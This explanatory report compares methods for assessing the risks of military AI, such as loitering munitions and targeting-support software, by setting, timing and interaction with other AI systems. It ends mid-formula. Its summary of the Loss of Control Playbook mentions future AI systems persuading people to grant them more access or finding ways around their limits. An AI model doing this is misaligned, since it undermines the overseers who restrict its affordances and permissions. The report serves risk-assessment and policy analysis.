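# Assessing the impact of military AI weapons: operating environment, deployment timing and interaction with other AI systems

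## What does an assessment of military AI have to decide?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan supplies, propose targets and, in some weapons, find and strike a target after a person activates the weapon. Assessing the impact of such a system means estimating in advance what harm it could do, to whom, and how likely that harm is, so that someone can decide whether to buy it, issue it to troops or send it on a particular mission. The main difficulty is that a system that is acceptable in one use can be dangerous in another.

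A loitering munition is a small uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors pick up something matching its target, then dives into it. A navy might launch one over open sea against enemy warships, which are large and distinctive, and the nearest civilians may be on a freighter twenty kilometres away. An army might launch an identical one over a town, where the targets are enemy trucks parked among civilian ones.

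The technical specification, which covers range, endurance, warhead weight and perhaps an error rate, is the same at sea and in the town. Suppose the software mistakes one civilian object in a hundred for a target. If five civilian vessels pass under the munition at sea, the chance that it misidentifies at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 percent. If 300 civilian vehicles pass under it in the town, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. These figures are invented and the calculation is crude. It treats the errors as independent, ignores the possibility that a real target appears first, and assumes the same error rate in a cluttered street as on open water, which probably understates the risk in the town. The example still suggests what an assessor has to find out from outside the specification: what else is in the area, how long the munition will circle, whether its crew can call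 it back, and whose other machines are operating nearby.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits on use usually matter far more. Civilian safety engineering has a similar idea, the "operational design domain", which is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) borrows this idea from self-driving cars and calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model.

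### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human carrying out those steps. UN texts call it a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), and in September 2026 government experts agreed on similar wording that adds loss of life. The person who launches such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

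Lundgren and Wood write in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the usual definition covers landmines, missile interceptors and radar-seeking missiles, some of them decades old. Some weapons can also operate with different degrees of autonomy. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues note in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that a loitering munition may switch between a mode in which a human authorises the strike and one in which the software carries it out. The Ukrainian firm TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on course for its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. An assessor who is told that a human approves every strike should therefore ask what happens when the link is lost.

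A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or courses of action to people who formally make the decision. Israel's Lavender is the best-known example. According to Wood and colleagues, who rely mostly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, Lavender scores people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat, using phone records, social-media connections and changes of address. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike, which keeps both systems outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. But human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). If an officer approves nearly everything on the list, who is killed depends on the quality of the list.

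Both kinds of system can use either rules written by engineers or models trained on examples. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition of the late 1980s, follows a written rule to home in on radar signals. Anyone who knows the rule can predict fairly well what the weapon will do, including where it will do the wrong thing. Developers train a model by feeding it many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. They don't write a rule for what a tank looks like, and can't reliably extract one from the trained model. They test the model on samples to learn how well it works, and the results hold for conditions like those in the samples. A mismatch between those conditions and the ones in use is called distribution shift.

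The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile trained the missile's model on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed, and ask whether that is enough. Running time is a rough measure, since well-chosen stills can vary far more than consecutive frames of film. The number of frames is also a rough measure, because it doesn't show which locations, weather conditions and backgrounds the images cover.

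A rule-based weapon can be predictable and still be unsafe. A landmine, for example, explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it.

### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight a war, already applies to all these systems. Assessments of weapons rely particularly on three of its rules, set out in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. These rules bind the people and states that use a weapon, whatever the software does.

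The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. It also forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. A warship's shape is more or less enough to identify it as a military objective. A pickup truck in a town becomes one through its use, such as carrying ammunition, and may look exactly like a pickup carrying vegetables. People are even harder to classify. Lundgren and Wood observe that machines generally identify vehicles and other platforms more reliably than they can assess whether a person is a combatant.

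Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for this judgement. Destroying a truck may bring little advantage on a quiet day but a large one an hour before an offensive, and the camera image doesn't show the difference. The person who launches an autonomous munition has to make the judgement beforehand, for every target it might select and for the whole time it is in the air.

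The third rule, precautions in attack, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. For the munition over the town, much of this depends on whether someone is watching the street and can still reach the aircraft by radio. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that such rules are harder to comply with when using autonomous weapons, because the weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit.

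Weapons are supposed to undergo a legal review before they reach the battlefield. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges the states bound by it to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers cannot examine every circumstance and in practice look at the expected ones, so they might approve the munition for use at sea on the condition that it is not used in towns. Some designs could fail review for any use. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon that keeps learning and can alter its own program in the field almost certainly could not undergo the testing that lawful use requires.

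### The decisions and who takes them

A legal review serves one decision among several. Titles and procedures vary between states, but the decisions themselves are much the same.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | What it turns on for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Defence ministry or its procurement agency | Whether the contract should demand features such as a recall link or a limit on flight time |
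| Approve | Minister or senior official, advised by lawyers and test engineers | Whether lawful uses exist, and on what conditions |
| Field | Leadership of the army, navy or air force | Whether crews have the training and the procedures to use it, and in which regions |
| Use on a mission | The commander responsible for the attack | Whether this attack, in this place and on this day, complies with the three rules |
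| Withdraw | The commander for a single mission; the armed service or the approving official for the whole stock | Whether results in the field still match the tests |

A briefing note from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, posted on the meeting page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), describes procurement as a consequential phase because that is when states specify how people and machines will work together, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A commander won't have a link for recalling a weapon unless someone ordered it at this stage.

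The commander decides whether to use the weapon on a mission. Under Australian doctrine, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and uses them to decide and lead. An assessment that serves the buyer well may be nearly useless to the commander, and vice versa, because they work with different knowledge and time. The buyer has months and a test range but has to guess how the weapon will be used. The commander knows the town and the enemy, but may have only minutes and cannot retest the model.

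The decision to withdraw a system tends to get the least attention, although a model's performance can drift after fielding and developers issue updates. A Harvard study group recommends continuous monitoring after deployment, with retesting and reapproval, in the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025). Someone has to define what triggers a new review. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for review after model updates, but according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues it does not define how substantial an update must be to require revalidation.

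### Three factors

What an assessor needs to know about a use, beyond the weapon itself, falls roughly under three factors.

The operating environment is the physical, human and electronic conditions in which forces use a system. It includes terrain, weather, light, the number of civilians and how they behave, objects that resemble the target, and jamming of radio or satellite navigation. It excludes the weapon's design, and it excludes other AI systems, which come under interaction. Environment and interaction can be hard to separate. For example, a jammer that an enemy soldier switches on is part of the environment, but if AI software runs the jammer and adapts to what the munition does, the two systems are interacting.

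Deployment timing covers when forces put a system into use and how long it runs. "When" refers both to the system's stage of development and to the moment in a crisis or war. The stage of development matters because a prototype rushed to the front carries different risks from a model with two years of field records. To show why the moment matters, Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI border patrol that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire. Apologies might settle the incident in a calm year but might not during a standoff. Duration includes the munition's hours in the air and the months that a fixed defence system stays switched on. In the invented example above, a longer flight means that more civilian vehicles pass underneath, which raises the chance of a wrongful strike.

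The speed at which a system makes decisions is separate from when and for how long it is deployed, though "time" can refer to either. Military writers use "decision cycle" for the sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and discuss how long it takes. The Belfer Center study group describes autonomous weapons as designed to cut the interval between detecting a target and firing from minutes to seconds. A munition with that capability can still circle for six hours before selecting its target in half a second, and a slow planning tool can enter service at the most dangerous time. Decision speed also affects the risk, mainly by leaving a person less time to intervene, but limiting a munition's flight time does not slow its software.

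Interaction is any effect of one AI system on another, whether they are on the same side or opposing sides. Examples include drones in a swarm that share data, a decision-support system that passes a wrong location to a munition, and two hostile patrol systems that react to each other's movements. The term excludes the relation between a weapon and its crew, which military documents often call "human-machine interaction". It also excludes objects without AI, such as an inflatable decoy tank, which are part of the environment. Wood and colleagues give the example of an armed drone that loses contact with the rest of its swarm. A single-weapon test would not show what the drone does then.

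Existing frameworks divide the subject differently from this report and from one another. Operational design domains for cars usually treat time of day as part of the environment. The UN's disarmament research institute sorts its scenarios for autonomous weapons by air, land and sea, and by whether the conflict is international. Lundgren and Wood offer a list of features to choose from, including swarming, and most of them describe the weapon.

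It is hard to find an adopted standard that uses all three factors together. In 2025 Simmons-Edler and colleagues found no binding standards for how states design, validate or deploy military AI. The 's closest candidates are texts from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group said in its 2023 report that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations. A later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), lists limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements. The list covers place and duration but not other AI systems. As the group's chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the version adopted in September 2026 requires that the use and anticipated effects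 of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". That phrase is broad enough to cover all three factors, but it names none of them. The United States, Britain, NATO and the engineering association IEEE have their own standards, and one of those may combine all three.

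## Should assessors examine the weapon, its AI functions or its use?

Assessors have to decide what to assess before they consider the operating environment, deployment timing and interaction with other AI systems. A single drone may carry separate software for navigating, recognising targets and steering the final dive, and some of the software that most affects who dies runs in a headquarters, not on a weapon. The weapon as delivered, though the obvious choice, may therefore not be the right unit to assess. Four groups of researchers have given different answers since 2025.

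An invented case helps to compare assessments of the weapon, its AI functions and its use. A brigade headquarters runs software that searches drone video and intercepted radio signals for enemy artillery. The software produces a ranked list of suspected gun positions with coordinates. An officer approves or rejects each position, and a gun crew fires at the approved ones. The software is a decision-support system, so rules written only for autonomous weapons would not apply to it.

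### One capability at a time

Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, deny that autonomous weapons form a class. People usually classify weapons by munition (nuclear or conventional), by how the munition reaches its target (a bullet from a gun, a bomb from a plane) or by purpose (shooting down aircraft). Engineers can add autonomous functions to nearly any of these, so weapons called "autonomous" may have little else in common. The label is also a poor guide to danger. Few people object to a robot that plans its own path, but using facial recognition to pick out human targets is deeply controversial. A decision-support system may greatly increase civilian deaths without being called an autonomous weapon. Assessors should therefore examine each autonomous capability.

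Conn and colleagues propose two sets of records. One is a public international database with four entries per capability: a name and technical description, the intended uses, the programming techniques and the known risks. The developer of each military system would keep the other, with eleven entries per capability, and probably classify it. Conn and colleagues encourage developers to report new capabilities, uses and risks to the public database.

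Their worked example is facial recognition. Its uses in the public database are identifying and locating targets, surveying potential threats and recognising friendly soldiers. The risks depend on what a weapon does with a match. A gun might fire only when it recognises one particular person, a loitering munition might pick a wanted person out of a public place, or a system might attack everyone with a shared characteristic, such as wearing glasses. The developer's record for a weapon that selects people in this way goes further. In condensed form it looks like this:

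| Category | Facial recognition entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Capability | Automated targeting by face, posture or behaviour |
| 2. Intended uses | Targeting people by their faces, bodies or movements |
| 3. Programming | Software interprets sensor signals; reference databases draw on field intelligence, open sources and social networks |
| 4. Known and anticipated risks | False matches and missed ones; no human check; added risks when paired with good navigation, which could help a dictator terrorise citizens |
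| 5. Internal components | Cameras, radar, microphones, recognition software |
| 6. External components | Cloud storage, computing infrastructure, networked sensors |
| 7. Design and research | Do the training data cover different people well enough? Why target people instead of facilities? |
| 8. Procurement and manufacture | The buyer's requirements may differ from the original design, and alterations may open vulnerabilities |
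| 9. Testing | Can the software tell that someone is wounded or surrendering? Does a disguise defeat it? What does a 96 percent recognition rate mean? |
| 10. Human training | Will supervisors trust a match too much? Is there room for doubt? |
| 11. Tactical deployment | Could the situation change between the human decision and the recognition? Do the data and the law fit this place? |

Suppose the 96 percent figure means that the software recognises 96 percent of wanted people and correctly passes over 96 percent of everyone else. If 10,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are wanted, the software will flag nine or ten wanted people and about 400 others, so roughly 98 percent of its matches will be wrong. At a checkpoint where half the people are wanted, only 4 percent of matches will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a record of a single capability has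 to describe where soldiers will use it.

For the artillery software, the developer would write separate records for detecting guns in video, locating radio transmitters and ranking the results. The officer's approval would not exempt any of these functions. That approval would be considered under human training, where the concern is automation bias.

A weapon can also fail even when each of its parts works as designed. The video detector might flag doubtful shapes because its designers expected a person to check them. The ranking software might then count every flag as evidence, and the officer might take a high rank to mean that several sources agree. Each record could look satisfactory on its own. Conn and colleagues acknowledge that components depend on one another, so an error in one can set off errors in others, and the cause is hard to trace afterwards.

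Their answer is partly in the record itself, where developers have to list risks that arise from pairing one capability with another and examine how capabilities affect each other, both at the design stage and in testing. Their answer also draws on aviation, where engineers and regulators treat an aircraft as part of a larger system that includes its manufacturers and pilots. After a mid-air collision, investigators search the aircraft's whole history, because the original failure may have occurred long before the flight.

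This partly solves the problem, but ten capabilities form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and developers can write little about combinations they haven't tried. Aviation practice also supports assessing the whole as well as the parts, since regulators certify complete aircraft. None of the eleven categories covers the complete weapon, so adding a record for the assembled system would help.

The records partly cover the operating environment, through the questions about data and place. They cover timing only as a system's progress from design to use, with no entry for whether there is a crisis or how many hours the system runs. "Interaction" in these records mostly means effects between capabilities within one system. Another AI system might be listed as an external component if it shares a network with the weapon, but an enemy's AI system would not.

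### Two tests for closer oversight

A defence ministry with hundreds of systems may want a quicker way to decide which need special scrutiny. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose singling out systems that meet two tests. First, the system must be unable to function without machine learning, and the learning must bring characteristic risks: misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, drifting after deployment or failing in unfamiliar surroundings. Second, at least one capability that depends on machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force, with some autonomy and "with or without human oversight".

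Those last words cover software that advises commanders, which can shape a lethal decision without carrying it out. Automation bias is a particular danger under time pressure or when it is unclear who may overrule the machine, and the model can drift without its users noticing. If a rule exempted every system with a human approver, developers could also easily avoid it by adding an approval button. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore list Lavender and Project Maven, an American command and targeting system, alongside loitering munitions such as Russia's Lancet. Confusingly, they call the whole group "AI-powered lethal autonomous weapon systems".

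The low threshold is deliberate. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their own capabilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which excludes most systems that armed forces have deployed.

The artillery software meets both tests. The rule-based Harpy fails the first, and so does a landmine. Conn and colleagues hold that AI techniques are not what makes a function ethically problematic, and they point to anti-personnel mines, which are problematic without AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply in effect that existing rules already cover older, predictable weapons, whereas trained models fail in ways those rules were not designed for. Their argument is a good reason to test trained models differently, but a weaker guide to which weapons are dangerous.

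Both tests give a yes or no for the system, and a loitering munition gets the same answer over open sea as over a town. The tests include environment and timing only through the model's tendencies, such as failing in new terrain or drifting over months. Neither test mentions other AI systems, although unpredictable escalation could well involve them.

### Sorting systems by kind

Wood and colleagues object to treating "military AI" as one thing, because a criticism that applies to one kind of system may not apply to another. They loosely group systems by function into decision support, autonomous targeting, operational support (such as maintenance and aerial refuelling) and office work.

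Different AI functions carry different risks. Facial recognition of the sort that Clearview AI has offered Ukraine raises concerns about bias and false matches. Software from Primer, another American firm, translates and summarises intercepted Russian speech. It raises few concerns about bias based on people's appearance, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. A model that predicts when aircraft need maintenance may learn too little about the worst failures, because crashes often destroy the aircraft's data. GAMECHANGER, which searches the US Defense Department's own policies, raises little concern because it mostly retrieves documents. But a tool that rewrote those policies might replace a legal term with a near-synonym that has a different legal meaning.

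Different AI weapons also raise different concerns. With "last-mile" autonomy, where software takes over after a crew has set tight limits or lost its link, the main concern is whether the software is reliable. A pilot commanding several uncrewed aircraft may have too much to follow, and commanders may come to see the pilot as a bottleneck. A swarm may coordinate in ways that people can't understand, either during the attack or when they review it.

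The artillery software recommends targets, a function that Wood and colleagues consider more fraught than processing intelligence because it lets people hand over the burden of deciding whom to kill, even when they formally keep the decision. They expect less of this problem with autonomous weapons. An assessor who followed their view would therefore focus most on how the software presents its list of suggested targets and whether the officer still forms a judgement.

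However, the boundaries between kinds are not sharp. Wood and colleagues concede that an intelligence tool and a target-recommendation tool can make the same mistake, and that only the significance of the output differs. If the developer renamed the list "possible gun positions", the software might move into the milder category even though the crew still shelled the same coordinates.

Lundgren and Wood have since suggested building definitions from modules, which works better for such cases. Assessors would start with a base definition and add the level of autonomy, the type of target and which functions are autonomous, using the military sequence of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Lundgren and Wood consider software that tracks a target chosen by a person much less troubling than software that finds a target and hands it to a person to track. Their base definition of an autonomous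 weapon, like the UN's wording, excludes the artillery software, but the software could still count as autonomous in the "find" function under their broader definition of an autonomous system.

Classifying weapons by type is the least informative approach for assessing operating environment, deployment timing and interaction with other AI systems. Wood and colleagues consider context important but leave it out for reasons of length. Classification by type covers interaction through swarms, where the interacting machines are on the same side.

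### Starting from the deployment

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, begin with how an AI system is used. They look beyond weapons and want to prevent any event in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system and serious harm follows. They focus on three things that the deploying organisation can decide. Assessing the system's capabilities would be the natural approach, they say, but researchers disagree about which capabilities matter, what skills make them up and at what level they become dangerous.

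The deployment context is the use together with the setting. Software that only scans old documents in a military archive poses different risks from software in a targeting system, though the military uses both. A system's affordances are its means of affecting the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Its permissions are what it may do with those means. For example, a system might be allowed to read a social-media site but not to post there.

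A context is high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe harm and if complexity or lack of time would help one failure set off others. A malfunction isn't necessarily more likely there. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards. For other uses, they would have the deployer remove every affordance and permission that the task does not require. In their example, an email assistant loses internet access and the permission to delete messages, because archiving them is enough. Either it can attach files from only one folder or the user approves each message before it is sent. The deployer repeats the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

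The artillery software is high-stakes from the start, whether or not an officer is involved. The assessor would then examine its connections. If the officer can pass coordinates to the gun crew, the software does not need a link to the guns. It may not need to redirect drones either, even if that would save time.

This approach covers interaction most fully, because the deployer has to trace how a failure could spread through connected systems, whether or not those systems use AI. But an assessor could easily leave out enemy software that reacts to the shelling, because it is not connected to anything in the headquarters. The approach uses "environment" to mean an institution or sector, such as the military, so it has no separate entry for terrain, weather or civilians. It addresses timing through the schedule for reassessment and the time available to respond.

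Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions make a system less useful, which creates pressure to loosen them. They also acknowledge that future systems might persuade people to grant them more access or find a way around the limits. They leave open how to measure whether a context is high-stakes. Nearly every military use of AI for targeting would qualify, so the label would not distinguish targeting on the open sea from targeting in a town.

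### What changes the assessment

All four approaches give an assessor some reason to examine the artillery software, but they differ more when someone alters it. The entries below are inferences because none of these researchers discusses such a tool.

| Change | Conn and colleagues | Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Wood and colleagues | Stix and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules replace the trained model | Update the programming entry | Drops out of scope | Same kind; fewer worries about training data | Still high-stakes, if it counts as AI |
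| The brigade moves from open steppe into a town | Revisit the data and deployment entries | Still in scope | Same kind | Same context, but reassess |
| The software sends approved coordinates straight to the guns | New external component; test again | Still in scope | Same kind | New affordance and permission to justify |
| The officer's approval disappears | Revisit risks and training | Still in scope | Becomes autonomous targeting | Weigh the loss of oversight |

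The move into the town is probably the most dangerous of these changes for civilians, but it doesn't change the result of the two tests or the classification by kind. That is acceptable if each approach is used for the decisions it suits. A ministry can use the two tests to decide which systems need special testing, and reviewers can use the classification to identify which dangers to look for. Capability records would help buyers and accident investigators. A commander would benefit most from the deployment approach, but would have to add the streets, the civilians and the jamming to it, and would still need a scale for judging how much risk is too much.

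A change in timing is harder to catch. Suppose the headquarters keeps the same software, town and officer, but switches the software on during the first night of a border crisis instead of the third month of a war. A mistaken strike could then start a war. Of the four approaches, only the instruction to reassess when the risk changes would clearly apply, and someone at the headquarters would first have to notice that the risk had changed.

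## How are the factors combined into a level of risk?

Before a commander can decide whether to launch, someone has to combine the facts about the weapon, its surroundings, the timing and other AI systems nearby into a risk rating, and decide which ratings are too high. *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, proposes what is probably the most developed method for autonomous weapons. The paper adapts a method from climate science because states were discussing how to manage the risks of these weapons without a shared way of assessing them.

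The harm autonomous weapons do depends heavily on context, as it does with heatwaves. The number of people who die in a heatwave depends on the temperature, but also on who is outdoors, how old they are and whether they can get somewhere cool. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, analyses climate risks in terms of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment*, Simpson, Mach and colleagues (2021) proposed adding people's responses as a fourth component, and Blanchard and colleagues use all four.

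### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Each component has "drivers", which are the particular conditions that raise or lower it.

A hazard is anything that could cause harm. The hazard from an autonomous weapon depends partly on the size of its warhead, how well its software recognises targets, and whether the weapon chooses targets or only navigates. A weapon that keeps learning in use may perform better but becomes harder to predict. Range and duration matter because a crew hundreds of miles away knows less about the scene and reacts more slowly. Hazards also include the usual weaknesses of trained models, such as vulnerability to poisoned training data or to images that an enemy has altered to fool the software.

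Exposure covers everything within the hazard's reach: civilians, soldiers, bridges, power plants, groundwater and data systems. Blanchard and colleagues also include legal and ethical values, such as the rule of distinction. Including values makes exposure hard to measure, because an assessor can't count them the way they can count cars in a street.

Vulnerability is whatever makes exposed people or things easier to harm. Soldiers are more vulnerable if they have little training with the weapon or rely on it too much. Civilians are more vulnerable if they cannot afford to leave, get no warning or depend on medical devices that an attack could disrupt. A weapon can also harm people without striking them. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on the psychological effects of drones in places such as Afghanistan and Pakistan, including children who stop going to school.

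Response means the safeguards already in place. Technical safeguards include remote deactivation, limits on operating time and geofencing, a software boundary that the weapon may not cross. Legal ones include outside audits, certification and liability rules, though few of these exist for autonomous weapons.

The operating environment and deployment timing affect the level of risk through all four components, as the table shows for a loitering munition over a town. Most entries in those two columns are based on drivers that Blanchard and colleagues list. The entries for interaction are inferences, because their list doesn't include other AI systems.

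| | Operating environment | Deployment timing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Streets unlike those in the training data | A long flight with little supervision | False targets that another munition passes on |
| Exposure | Civilians, bridges and power plants in reach | Vehicles that pass during the flight | Other AI systems that use the same data |
| Vulnerability | People who cannot leave | Crews who go into action before they finish training | Systems that accept the munition's reports unchecked |
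| Response | Geofencing | Limits on flight time; attacking when the streets are empty | One stop command for all the munitions |

The climate method also treats responses as possible causes of harm, but the military version does so only in part. Simpson and colleagues point out that growing crops for fuel can cut emissions but take land away from food. Blanchard and colleagues define a response as something that reduces risk, though they recognise "ancillary" risks from regulation itself, such as losing the benefits of a weapon that might have complied with the law better than soldiers do. But a technical safeguard can also be a hazard. A remote-deactivation link, for instance, gives an enemy a way to switch the weapon off or perhaps take it over.

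### Aggregating, compounding and cascading

Drivers aggregate when they are independent and their effects simply accumulate. Simpson and colleagues give the example of a wildfire and an earthquake that happen at the same time. Suppose a munition over the town wrongly strikes a civilian vehicle on 2 percent of flights because its software misidentifies targets, and on another 3 percent because of an unrelated steering fault. The total is just under 5 percent. (All the figures for the munition are invented.)

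Drivers compound when they affect one another or act on the risk in combination. In the summer of 2018, for example, extreme heat in Europe buckled railway lines while severe drought lowered rivers and restricted shipping, the alternative to rail. An enemy jammer could similarly defeat a munition's safeguards. Suppose the software selects a civilian vehicle on 10 percent of flights and the crew fails to call the munition back in 20 percent of those cases, which gives the 2 percent above. The jammer disturbs satellite navigation, so the munition drifts over a busier street and the chance of selecting a civilian vehicle rises to 30 percent. It also weakens the radio link, so the crew now fails to call the munition back in 90 percent of those cases.

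If the jammer affected only navigation, the chance of a wrongful strike would be 6 percent (0.3 × 0.2). If it affected only the radio, the chance would be 9 percent (0.1 × 0.9). An assessor who added these two increases to the 2 percent baseline (0.1 × 0.2) would expect 13 percent. The actual figure is 27 percent (0.3 × 0.9), because the jammer makes the mistake both more likely to happen and less likely to be corrected.

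In a cascade, one event sets off others. For example, drought kills trees, the dead trees feed wildfires, and the burnt slopes give way in landslides. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a malfunction could lead to a chain of unintended attacks. The first munition might hit a civilian truck, and others nearby might classify the explosion as a sign of an enemy position and dive on the same street. In the jamming case, compounding made one wrongful strike more likely, but this cascade would also kill more people.

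Risks can combine with each other, just as their drivers can. Blanchard and colleagues call risks that come from outside the weapon "extrinsic". For example, allies on a joint mission may follow different rules for their weapons, a supply problem may delay a safety component, or political tension may push a government to deploy a weapon before testing it fully. This last risk makes deployment timing especially difficult, because governments are most likely to rush a weapon into service during a crisis, when a mistake could do the most damage.

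The assessor lists the drivers, considers how they combine, and then judges how severe and how likely the harm would be. There is no formula for these steps, so two assessors could agree on every driver and still reach different judgements.

### The matrix

Blanchard and colleagues combine the two judgements in a matrix, which they present as an illustration. Likelihood runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

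| Severity | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The matrix assigns the same weapon different levels of risk at sea and in the town, which a classification by weapon type does not. If mistaking a civilian vessel or vehicle for a target counts as serious, the munition from the start of the report poses a negligible risk at sea (about 5 percent) and an extreme one in the town (about 95 percent). Compounding effects can also raise the level of risk. If the jammer affects only navigation or only the radio, the risk stays negligible (6 or 9 percent), but if it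 affects both, the risk is high (27 percent).

The example also counts against a remark by Blanchard and colleagues that likelihood depends mainly on hazard and response. Only exposure differed between the sea and the town, so an assessor who took the remark literally could badly underestimate the risk in the town.

A bigger gap is that the matrix doesn't state the period its likelihoods cover. One flight at sea has a 5 percent chance of a serious error and is rated negligible. Twenty such flights have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, and are rated extreme. A ministry approving the whole stock and a commander launching one munition could both use the matrix correctly and get opposite ratings. They would at least have to write down whether a rating covers a flight, a month or a war.

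### Adjusting for weak evidence

A likelihood of 0.10 might come from thousands of trials or from an engineer's hunch. Blanchard and colleagues therefore want assessors to grade their background knowledge as strong, medium or weak. The grade depends on how much relevant data they have, whether their assumptions are sound, how well they understand the system and whether experts agree. Assessors would then adjust the likelihood to reflect the grade, following the risk analyst Terje Aven. In Blanchard and colleagues' example, a targeting error with a likelihood below 0.20 and weak background knowledge could count as the same level of risk as an enemy attack on the software with a likelihood of 0.20–0.40 and strong background knowledge.

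In effect, weak evidence moves the first risk one column to the right. The rating for a serious harm then rises from negligible to high, skipping low. That is a large jump for one column, but it is sensible because it prevents anyone from rating the risk of serious harm as negligible for a weapon they have hardly studied. The rating for a moderate harm would rise only from negligible to low, and the rating for a light harm would stay negligible.

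The adjustment is incomplete because Blanchard and colleagues do not specify how far medium knowledge should move a rating, or what to do when the likelihood is well known but the severity is a guess. The adjustment also lets a developer improve a weapon's rating by collecting better evidence or, with much less effort, by describing the existing evidence as strong.

### Rare catastrophes

The matrix underrates the risk of escalation. Suppose two rival states send AI-controlled patrol boats into a disputed strait, and there is a 3 percent chance that the boats misread each other and start a war. Although the harm is major, the likelihood is below 0.20, so the risk is rated low. If there is also a 65 percent chance that the boats will tear some fishing nets, a light harm, that risk is rated high. An official who dealt with the highest ratings first would therefore address the damage to the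 nets before the risk of war.

The first column is part of the problem because it covers probabilities from almost one in five to one in a billion. The top row is also too broad. It has no upper limit, so bombing an apartment block by mistake and starting a nuclear war could both count as major. In the US Army's *Risk Assessment Matrix*, by comparison, a catastrophic harm gets a medium rating even when it is unlikely.

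The adjustment for weak evidence helps, but it raises the rating because the chance of war is uncertain, when even a small chance should be enough. Nobody has good data on how often rival AI systems would start a war, so the assessor would move the patrol boats one column to the right and rate the risk as high. If researchers later established firmly that the chance was 3 percent, the rating would fall back to low, although most governments would worry about a 3 percent chance of war. Narrower bands below 0.20 and a separate row for wars between states would fix most of this problem.

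Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that risk matrices have many critics and call theirs an initial framework. They mention two main refinements. With "fuzzy" categories, a likelihood of 0.19 could belong partly to the first column and partly to the second, which would make the change from negligible to high more gradual. With continuous scales instead of cells, an assessor could plot a risk as a point with a band of uncertainty around it. Either would reduce the effect of arbitrary boundaries, but someone would still have to decide how seriously to take a small chance of a disaster. Blanchard and colleagues also point to Bayesian diagrams, in which the probability of one event depends on others. These seem better suited to compounding risks, since they could directly represent the jammer's effect on navigation and the radio.

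They worry more about subjectivity. Different regulators might rate similar deployments differently, or one regulator might change its mind from year to year, and developers would then stop taking the ratings seriously. Stating the background knowledge makes such disagreements easier to trace but does not settle them.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A rating does not settle whether states should allow a weapon. That also depends on how much risk they will accept in return for what the weapon offers, which Blanchard and colleagues call risk appetite. They express it with the Weight Formula of the legal theorist Robert Alexy, which describes how to balance one principle against another:

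W = (Ix · Wx) / (Cy · Wy)

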